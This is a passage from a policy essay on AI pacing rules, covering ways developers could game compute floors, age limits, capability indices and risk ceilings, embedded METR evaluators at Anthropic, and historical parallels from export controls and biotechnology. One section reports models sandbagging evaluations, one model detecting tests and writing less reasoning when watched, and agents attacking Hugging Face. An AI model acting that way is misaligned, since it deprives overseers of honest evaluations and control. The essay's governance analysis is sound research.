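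The auditors would also need access to the companies. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's proposal noted that the only demonstrated case of an outside evaluator with an employee's access is at Anthropic, where the evaluation organisation METR has it by agreement. Anthropic could cooperate while the findings had little effect on its work, then narrow the access when an audit was about to constrain its training. Another reader suggested copying the rules for banks, where examiners have a legal right to inspect the records and can arrive unannounced.

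## How could developers obey the letter of a pacing rule and defeat its purpose?

Even an examiner who arrives unannounced and reads every record will find no breach if the company has followed the rule's exact words. There are examples in both arms control and export control.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred its parties from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". Less than a month after it took effect, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a missile that would enter an orbital path, then brake and fall on its target before circling the planet once. He did not call this a violation, because the missile would never complete an orbit. As *The governance misspecification problem* explains, it would still have let the Soviets strike from space and evade the American early-warning system. The United States extended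 that system to detect such missiles, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to an explicit ban on them.

Soviet engineers had started work on the missile years before the treaty, so they had not designed it to fit the wording, but Nvidia did design chips to fit a rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within about a month the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with its data exchange cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Both modified chips did the arithmetic of AI training as fast as the originals.

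The slower connections did use up some of the chips' processing capacity. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s, and its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. But V3 was still close to the frontier, which the export limits were supposed to prevent. In October 2023 the American government dropped the test of data exchange, and its new limits on processing performance covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which did much less arithmetic but had very fast memory and so was good at running finished models. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025.

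Officials could respond each time because Nvidia sold its chips openly. But a pacing rule applies to research inside a company, where outsiders may never see a workaround like the H800.

### A pause, or 70 per cent for customers

The pause is the simplest option in AI Futures Project's list. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. An inspector would have to confirm that no chips were doing anything else. Frontier training would stop, but AI Futures Project concedes that staff could keep finding ways to serve the same answers with less compute, and that companies could generate training data for use after the pause.

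Suppose a company needs six more months to generate data with its current models and then four months to train its next one. A legislature announces a six-month pause that will begin in three months. The company moves chips from other work and finishes generating the data before the pause begins. Its next model is then ready after 3 + 6 + 4 = 13 months instead of ten, so the six-month pause delays the model by only three months. AI Futures Project offers no specific remedy for this and treats the pause as a stopgap. A pause without notice would help, but it would be hard to arrange because legislatures debate in public.

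The second option lets companies keep earning income and doing some research. They must use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers, and must also meet the minimum for published safety research. AI Futures Project describes two ways to get around the 70 per cent requirement. An outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to generate and grade training data, and sell the data back. The company could then count that compute as serving a customer, even though it had gone towards the company's next model. Or the company could train on the logs of its ordinary customers' conversations.

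As a remedy, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on any data they save while serving customers. AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh. It would prefer auditors inside the company, who would check that the customers were genuine and that neither kind of data was used in training.

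Both promises would also block some harmless or useful work. So much text and code now involves AI that a company buying a data set could hardly be sure no model had helped produce it. The company could also read customers' conversations to find where a model misbehaves, but could not train on them to correct the fault. But the ban on purchases may also be too narrow. An outside firm could use the model to work out a better training method and send back the method instead of data.

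Some ways of gaming the floor would do little damage. A company short of customers could fill its 70 per cent by having the model think longer about every question. That would be wasteful, but the chips would not be used for research.

It matters more that the floor is a percentage. The 70 per cent floor leaves at most 30 per cent of a company's compute for everything else. A company that used 60 per cent of its compute for research before the rule could do as much research as before by doubling its total compute. It would also have to find customers for 1.4 times its entire former compute, perhaps by cutting prices, but a company that keeps building data centres may do both without trying to evade the rule. AI Futures Project mentions absolute limits as an alternative. Its own proposal relies on the government to measure how fast capabilities are rising and adjust the percentages.

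### Nine months behind

Under the age limit, a model could conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI Futures Project likes the limit partly because it would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The public would also probably get each new model before the company's researchers could use it for AI research, so outsiders would have some time to respond.

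A rough calculation shows how much a waiting period might slow development. If a generation of models takes b days to build with help from the one before, and that help is unavailable for the first w days, then

time per generation ÷ time without the rule = (b + w) ÷ b

| Days to build a generation | 14-day wait | 75-day wait | 270-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.08 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10 |

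The 14-day wait is Anthropic's, and 75 days is the middle of the range Amodei recommends for a law. These figures are upper limits, since researchers would carry on with older models during the wait. But the same wait slows development much more when progress is fast, so AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow development only a little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own delay.

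An inspector would need to know when each model finished training and what it has done since. AI Futures Project leaves auditors to decide what counts as assisting research. Rewriting the training code counts, unlike correcting the payroll, but it is harder to classify tasks such as repairing the file storage that researchers use or summarising a meeting about next year's training plans. If auditors counted only direct work on training, a company could give a new model general programming tasks and have an older one assemble the results. But if they counted everything that helps researchers, the company could barely use the new model.

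An exemption for safety research would create another gap. To narrow it, AI Futures Project suggests allowing safety research only on the compute whose results the company must publish. Auditors could then check where a project ran instead of judging what it was for.

Developers also partly control the finishing date, because they keep training models after release. If every update restarted the nine-month waiting period, a company that fixed a security flaw in its research model would lose the use of it for another nine months, so companies would put off repairs. If updates did not count, a company could use new reasoning training to make a nine-month-old model far more capable. Auditors could compare the model's test scores before and after each update and restart the waiting period only after a large gain. The rule would then be close to a variant that limits how capable a research model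 may be, whatever its age, which AI Futures Project considers more complicated.

### Limits tied to measured capability

A government needs a numerical measure of capability to limit it directly or to adjust the compute floors as it rises. AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Auditors would have to see evaluations of models that companies use only internally. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

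Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but they would want low ones if a high score meant less compute for research. Much of what people have learned about inflated benchmark results would then apply in reverse. A company could concentrate on abilities that the index leaves out or counts lightly, so that the index rose slowly while the models became more useful for AI research. AI Futures Project would include private benchmarks, which are harder to target, and might build the index around dangerous abilities such as automating AI research.

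A company might also train its models to do worse on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs of training for low scores.

The review of records would catch only a company that did this on purpose. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments in which models chose to underperform on evaluations they recognised, which might leave no trace in anyone's training plans. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. OpenAI released Astra after the testers told the company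 they could not tell whether the model was safe.

Those tests concerned Astra's behaviour more than its abilities, but the same difficulty would affect a capability limit. Unlike a count of FLOP, a capability score can be wrong because the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

### A ceiling on risk

Under the risk ceiling, several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

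The example of 1 per cent a month comes from guesses about one dangerous stretch of development, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly every cognitive task. AI Futures Project supposes that this would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the ceiling could reduce the chance to around 40 per cent. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them causes a takeover is

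1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42 per cent

AI Futures Project calls this an enormous risk to permit and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit total risk. If pacing stretched the same transition to 30 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^(3 × 30), or about 60 per cent, even if every company stayed within the ceiling. A company could also divide a dangerous step, such as giving a new model control of its research, into three smaller steps a month apart, each of which might stay within the ceiling even though the whole step would exceed it. A limit on total risk would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to decide when the dangerous period began and ended.

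Otherwise, the risk ceiling matches its purpose more closely than the other rules do. Under a risk ceiling, but not under a compute floor, a company would get credit for choosing a training method that was safer but ten times less efficient, or for withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving.

With fewer gaps in the wording to exploit, a company would do better to try to influence the assessors. AI Futures Project expects companies to press them for low estimates and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. Combining several estimates helps if only one assessor gives in. Suppose four of five equally weighted assessors put the risk at 2 per cent and the fifth, after heavy lobbying, puts it at 0.2 per cent. The average is 1.64 per cent, which is still over the ceiling. But if all five depend on the company for access, their estimates may be biased in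 the same direction. AI Futures Project also warns that a badly run ceiling could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

The wording of a rule can be so loose that developers don't need to pressure the assessors. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy. Rodriguez gives the example of OpenAI, which updated its framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

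### Amodei's second essay

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes both countable and judged rules. He sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Common Dreams, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. The last principle would block a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until its safety and security had improved to match.

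The speed limit is the only requirement an inspector can check by counting 60 or 90 days. Somebody has to judge whether a risk assessment is honest and whether safety has improved enough.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. He called six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. This is some evidence that a company can use a delay well, though Anthropic chose the length and will decide for itself whether to extend it.

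thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, supports mandatory risk reports but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. His evidence that companies can game them comes from Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He describes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". If a company ignores the spirit of the exercise, he thinks, the most that outsiders can do is notice.

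The company could have two documents in good faith, since the law attaches penalties to one of them and its lawyers have good reason to promise little in that one. This strengthens the objection, because even a well-meaning company will write more cautiously once the report is compulsory. Mowshowitz has found the existing reports from Anthropic and OpenAI valuable because they often include information that is alarming or embarrassing for the company. A law could produce more reports but leave less of that information in each.

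Amodei's plan does partly address companies that obey only the letter of a rule. In a passage that thezvi quotes with approval, he says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A company that waited the required 60 days and then ran a reckless experiment could still be held liable if it caused harm. This would deter some carelessness, but courts act only after the harm has occurred, and damages would do little about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

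### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Most of the remedies for gaming depend on evaluators who can see what a company is doing. In his first essay, Amodei said that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed its stated practices, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Anthropic put this into practice in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

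The arrangement followed an argument in which, CNA reports, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible and can't veto METR's findings. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

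METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic may share details of architecture after an internal review when the stakes justify it. These limits matter less for a waiting period, because METR mostly needs to know when a model finished training and how staff have used it since. To enforce the 70 per cent floor, however, an auditor would have to distinguish an ordinary customer from a contractor that makes training data, without reading what either had asked the model to do. The auditor could look at contracts, payments and the data going into training instead, but this would be harder.

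Anthropic's redactions limited how far METR could communicate its more detailed estimates in a report published in November. The report came from a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed staff and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI.

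In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but it applies to nearly any detailed finding about the speed of AI research, which is what the enforcers of a pacing rule would most need to know. A law could get around this by requiring that the full report go to a government office and that only the redacted one be published.

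The companies also have some influence over METR. It accepts no payment from them, but Scripps News notes that they provide the access and model use its evaluations depend on. Companies choose their own evaluators from the few available, and ChinaTalk describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust". If a company ended METR's access after a dispute, the public might not trust any other evaluator.

It is also unclear whether six people are enough. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators permanently station examiners at large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.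 He has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but it is hard to see how such a small team could verify several pacing rules and also assess risk. thezvi thinks the companies are giving less access than they promised, mainly to protect their intellectual property.

### Counting or judging

A company can get round a rule that sets a numerical limit without corrupting anyone. Chinese firms that bought H800s broke no law and needed no official to overlook the purchases. When a rule relies on an assessor's judgment, clever design gains a company little, because the assessor can still recognize the danger. Corruption is the greater worry with this kind of rule, since a biased estimate leaves no breach on record.

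The choice therefore depends partly on whom one distrusts. People who mainly fear that AI companies will find ways around a rule should prefer assessors with wide discretion, while those who fear that a government will favour its friends, or that companies will capture the assessors, should accept a cruder rule. The remedies for evasion narrow the difference, since nearly all of them add judgement to a rule based on things that can be counted. Auditors have to decide whether a customer is genuine, whether a model is assisting research and whether an update has made it much more capable. These questions are narrower than how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe, and two auditors who disagree can go back to the same records.

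A government could also impose both kinds of rule. A company trying to evade them would then have to both find a gap in the count and persuade the assessors. But honest companies would be subject to the mistakes of both rules, and the protection would be weaker than it looked if the same six people were responsible for each.

### Thresholds modelled on bank regulation

Mehta proposes requirements that change with the risk, modeled on the Basel III standards that bank regulators adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Under Basel III, a bank with riskier assets must fund itself with more of its owners' money, which absorbs losses. Regulators can demand a further buffer when lending across the economy grows unusually fast. For an AI company, the buffers would be safeguards on the models it uses internally, such as isolation from networks, restrictions on tools, mandatory audits and slower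 deployment.

Mehta measures the damage a misaligned model could do as

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model with C = 10²⁶ FLOP, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 4 × 10²⁵. A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent experts with better access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts for five times as much as an hour of sending it questions from outside. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model that scores badly gets larger buffers.

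To make gaming harder, Mehta bases the buffers on measurements over a trailing period of weeks to a few quarters. Suppose a company runs at a score of 120 for 89 days and cuts it to 60 for the day of an inspection. A test on that day alone would give 60, while the 90-day average would be 119. Some European banks whose regulators looked at their balance sheets on the last day of each quarter did something similar, borrowing noticeably less on that day and then going back to normal.

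An average rises slowly after a sudden jump in capability, so Mehta adds triggers that tighten the safeguards at once if a model crosses a danger threshold declared in advance. An index of how fast capabilities are rising across the leading companies would also guide the size of the buffers. The official in charge would have to respond publicly to the index but could still depart from it, as bank regulators can. This combines a measurement with the official's judgement and makes it harder to distort that judgement unnoticed.

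The scoring also has a weakness, because A measures a model's autonomy relative to rival systems. If rivals built systems twice as autonomous, the example model's A would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score would halve, although the model would be no safer. Mehta thinks it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, but all companies' systems could become more dangerous while each company's autonomy score stayed the same. The compute term and the index of rising capabilities would reflect some of that added danger.

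Reach is also hard to define when only a few hundred researchers use a model, but they use it to build its successor. Mehta would give highly capable models a minimum R so that they never count as harmless, though the effect would depend largely on how high that minimum was. He suggests starting with a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies he has in mind can require companies to report.

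## Why do rules stay in force after they stop tracking risk?

Unlike Mehta's scale for autonomy, most rules set a fixed number that somebody has to change. Between 1991 and 2002, the American government raised its limit on supercomputer exports almost a thousandfold. By then, its officials had concluded that the rule had failed because they kept changing the number without changing the measure.

### The supercomputer limit

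The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *The governance misspecification problem* puts the first limit, 195 MTOPS, in 1991. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, date it to 1992. They explain that only a few supercomputers existed before the advances of the 1990s, and American firms made nearly all of them. Each was a single machine, so it made sense to rate machines one at a time.

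Ordinary computers soon caught up. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose as follows. (Military buyers had a lower limit from 1996 to 2000.)

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

By 2004 new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the faster ones would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

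Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that worked together on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the auditing office of Congress, states that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit was 28,000. A research centre in India had one such cluster, though not necessarily one that large. India was among the countries that needed a licence for a single machine above the limit.

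The Clinton administration gave up on MTOPS as a measure in its last days. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), Bill Reinsch of the Commerce Department described "the futility of hardware controls". Officials wanted to control specialised military software instead, much of which was already classified. But a November 1997 law required them to keep an MTOPS limit for countries such as China and Russia. They raised it to 85,000, about the combined performance of 32 Pentium III processors, and asked Congress to repeal the requirement. The House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in May 2003, and MTOPS remained in use until 2006.

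### Why a higher number did not help

Suppose the limit for each machine is L, and a buyer links n machines that are just below it. The cluster's performance is about

e × n × L

where e is the share of the machines' combined speed that the buyer can actually use. If L is 28,000 and e is a half, five machines reach 70,000 MTOPS. If the government cut L to 7,000, the buyer would need 20 machines. No value of L puts a ceiling on the total, because the rule does not limit n.

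MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended mainly on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly memory could supply data. In 1997 a group of experts convened by the Defense Department found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

Each increase also moved the limit further from the danger. Officials estimated what manufacturers would soon be selling in bulk and set the limit slightly higher. In August 2000, for example, they expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they chose 28,000. Defense officials later said that the 2002 limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. But the computing needed to design a weapon does not rise when faster computers go on sale. American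 engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a machine of 958 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) cites a 2001 government study which concluded that 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. A limit of 190,000 MTOPS could not keep such people from the computers they needed, even if the earlier limit of 195 had.

The market forecasts weren't reliable either. In his report to Congress justifying the 2002 increase, the president named ten companies that he said would soon sell machines close to the new limit. GAO contacted them that May and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. The forecast had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it independently.

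The measure finally changed after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American regulations the following April. The new rating is

W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

where R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. Machines with vector processors were harder to imitate with a cluster of ordinary computers, so the new formula was a real improvement. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of how officials had arrived at the new limit of 0.75. Since 2002 the government had licensed 29 computers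 for export with extensive conditions, and under the new limit all but one could have gone to countries such as China without a licence. Governments then had to raise this limit too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) reported one increase, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was still revising the rules built on the formula.

### Who kept it in force?

Officials who loosen a rule can expect blame if something goes wrong afterwards, whereas few people notice the sales or discoveries that a strict rule prevents. Congress had reason to worry, because in 1997 a Sun computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute, and Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to put 16 IBM computers in a nuclear weapons laboratory. Fear of blame may explain the vote of 2003, but presidents still changed the limit seven times between 1993 and 2002. They may have felt safe because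 an official who raises a limit to match what is on sale can say that the buyer would have got the machine anyway. An official who abolishes the limit cannot say this about the most powerful machines.

The computer industry campaigned to loosen the limit, which does not fit another common explanation, that a rule survives because it protects established firms from competition. CCIA (2000), one of the industry's trade associations, welcomed an increase as "a temporary reprieve", and a letter from another industry group prompted the increase of 2002. But each increase gave the firms less reason to fight for a better measure. By 2002 the American limit was 190,000 MTOPS while other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still used 28,000, so American exporters had an advantage over foreign rivals.

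The computer export controls stayed in force even though several officials and agencies were responsible, at least on paper, for reviewing them. The 1997 law required the president to justify each change to Congress, and GAO had to check the justification. A 1985 directive required the Defense Department to assess the effects of technology exports every year, but it had not done so. When GAO recommended an expert panel in December 2000, the Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but could not document any study. A later review of computer controls had no deadline and no formal terms of reference. Commerce convened the panel in 2004. GAO also recorded, regarding an earlier recommendation, that the two departments had studied only a few alternatives to MTOPS and planned no further action.

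The 1997 law made this worse by requiring a report only when the president changed the limit. He had to show that a higher limit was safe, but nobody had to show that the existing one did any good. The officials who reviewed the limit also believed they lacked the authority to replace the measure it used. A clause that ends a rule unless somebody renews it would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep the rule.

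Finally, keeping a rule can become a way to show that one takes the danger seriously. In a Senate debate in 2001, Jon Kyl said that the fight against proliferation must include "some degree of self-discipline within our own borders". If legislators valued the limit mainly as a symbol, they would probably defend its existence and care less about its level. Congress did roughly that when it cut the waiting period before the limit could be raised from six months to 60 days in 2000, but refused to repeal the rule in 2003.

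A more practical explanation is that repeal would also have ended the requirements to give advance notice of sales and to check afterwards where the computers had gone. These checks had some value, though by 2002 American inspectors were about 700 checks behind in China. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report an argument that an imperfect benchmark was better than none when there was no clear alternative. Legislators who believed this could sincerely have voted to keep a measure they knew was bad.

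### Two rules in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that they might create a new disease. They asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the dangers, and helped write guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued in 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the others to four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one designed for the most dangerous germs.

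Scientists then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into the weakened strain of gut bacteria that most laboratories used. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Specialists in infectious disease also concluded that added DNA was very unlikely to enable this strain to cause an epidemic. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s it had exempted most such experiments or moved them to the lowest level of containment.

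The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms requires a permit to release them into the environment, whether in field trials or as crops for sale. It exempts older methods in which breeders cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals. Gene editing, which became practical about a decade later, can make a single chosen change without adding foreign DNA. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only methods that had a long record of safe use when the directive was written. A breeder therefore needed a permit to plant a variety with a single deliberate mutation, even though varieties with many random mutations from the older methods were exempt.

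This makes little sense if risk depends only on the plant, but the court also worried that the new methods could produce altered varieties much faster and in far greater numbers, so mistakes might spread before anyone noticed them. Three years later, a European Commission study found the law unfit for some of the new techniques. The Commission proposed a reform in July 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The new rules would apply two years after entering into force, so the 2001 law still governs gene-edited plants in 2026.

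The two histories differ because NIH had the power to change its own rules. Its director could revise the guidelines on the advice of a committee that met several times a year. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to put controls into law, but none passed. If one had, loosening the rules might have required a vote like the one that kept MTOPS. Fear of blame doesn't explain the difference, because it was strong in both cases. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and NIH would have been an obvious target for blame after any accident.

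In Europe, the Commission could update several technical annexes of the directive without new legislation, but changing the list of exempt methods required a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of enough member governments. England inherited the directive when Britain left the EU. Ministers there relaxed the requirements for field trials of many gene-edited plants in 2022, and the UK Parliament passed a broader law in 2023. They had much the same scientific evidence as the EU and far fewer people to persuade, although a government eager to show the benefits of leaving may also have moved faster than usual.

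An experiment could show whether bacteria carrying a virus infected mice, but the European dispute was also about patents, labels and whether organic farmers could keep their crops free of edited plants, which no safety test would settle. Organic producers had a commercial interest in keeping the old rules, which gives some support to the theory that firms protected by a rule keep it in force. But large seed companies wanted the reform.

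The scientists who had asked for the American guidelines were among those who later wanted them loosened. This helped their case, because nobody could easily accuse them of never having cared about the danger. But more research would also benefit their careers, and NIH was funding the work it regulated. A body with NIH's power and interests could have loosened the rules without good evidence.

### Systems more powerful than GPT-4

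In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Neither the pause nor the moratorium happened.

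The letter asked for time to develop safety protocols, so it would be unfair to treat its GPT-4 threshold as a permanent limit. But suppose a government had written that threshold into law without an end date, as Congress did with MTOPS. The law would now cover every frontier model and many that hobbyists run at home. GPT-4 answered about 39 per cent of the science questions in GPQA correctly when the test came out in late 2023. Since late 2025 the best models have scored above 90 per cent on its hardest questions. The small model gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, scores about 70 per cent on those questions and runs on a good laptop.

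An inspector would also have to decide what "more powerful" means. The laptop model is much better than GPT-4 at reasoning but much worse at recalling facts. Training compute would be easier to check, and outside estimates put GPT-4's at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a limit at that level would miss DeepSeek-R1, which is clearly more capable than GPT-4 and was trained with about a sixth as much compute. OpenAI also removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, so the inspector would need an archived copy for comparison.

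Supporters of the letter can reasonably reply that if every developer had obeyed such a law, nobody would have trained the laptop model, and the line would still separate what existed from what did not. Because the line now catches so much, introducing it today would be disruptive, but that doesn't show it would have failed if governments had enforced it from the start. This reply depends, however, on worldwide compliance. If only American companies had stopped, their government would have faced the old argument about supercomputers, that buyers could get the same thing elsewhere.

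The same causes would probably have kept this limit in force too. OpenAI would have owned the most powerful model the law allowed, so it would have had a commercial reason to defend the limit. Legislators who moved the limit would have been responsible for whatever the next model did. The easiest course would have been to raise it each year to just above the best model already in use somewhere. That would have restrained almost no one, but it would have saved everyone from embarrassment.

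### When an old rule may still be useful

People can also be too quick to call a rule obsolete. By 2002, many officials and experts thought clusters had made the supercomputer limit useless. Yet a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. GAO noted that some countries had struggled to build clusters. Without a manufacturer's software, their operators had to do much of the work by hand, such as scheduling hundreds of separate problems. For these countries, e in the formula above was low, and the limit probably still slowed some of their weapons research.

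A rule may also guard against a danger its drafters didn't foresee. Few people in 2023 worried about anything like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but a pause at GPT-4, if it had held, would have prevented it. An official reviewing that limit in 2025, unaware that such an attack was coming, might have recommended repeal because critics had been right about GPT-4 itself.

People can use this argument to defend any rule forever, so its supporters should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. That evidence depends on why the rule is supposed to be obsolete.

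If critics say that a rule is easy to get around, somebody can test the claim by trying. For the supercomputer limit, the government could have given a team of ordinary engineers a budget for uncontrolled parts and asked them to run a weapons designer's programs. For a limit on AI models, evaluators could take the best model below the line, add good tools and further training, and see whether it can do what the rule is meant to prevent. If it can, the limit does little to prevent that harm, which may still be as serious as ever.

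If critics say that the danger was never real, a clean record under the rule is poor evidence, because the rule may be the reason for it. Even a clean record without the rule can mean little. Suppose n models are released, each with an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this falls below 5 per cent only when p is more than about

3 ÷ n

After a hundred such models without a catastrophe, we could be fairly confident only that each had less than a 3 per cent chance of causing one, and that limit is far too high to accept. The next model will also be more capable than those hundred, so their record is weaker evidence about its risk. For common harms such as bad medical advice, there are millions of conversations to examine, so the same calculation gives a much more useful answer.

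A better test would probably reveal the danger if it existed. The polyoma experiment was persuasive because the scientists chose a virus that infects mice easily, and they could run it because the guidelines allowed risky work inside a sealed laboratory. The European exemption, by contrast, required a long record of safe use, which a method can hardly build in Europe while the law discourages people from using it. Similarly, unless a ban on training anything above GPT-4 had let somebody train such a model under close supervision, nobody could have studied the prohibited models to find out whether the ban was still needed.

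## What mechanisms have been proposed for revising the rules?

Officials who learn that a rule has stopped working still need a way to change it. Under the supercomputer limit, they could raise the number but not replace the metric. The European Commission could update some annexes of the directive on genetically modified organisms, but not the list of exempt methods. Revision mechanisms differ in what triggers them, who decides, how long the decision takes and which failures they can fix. Most of the evidence about them comes from outside AI, because few rules on AI research are old enough to have needed revision.

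### Purpose clauses

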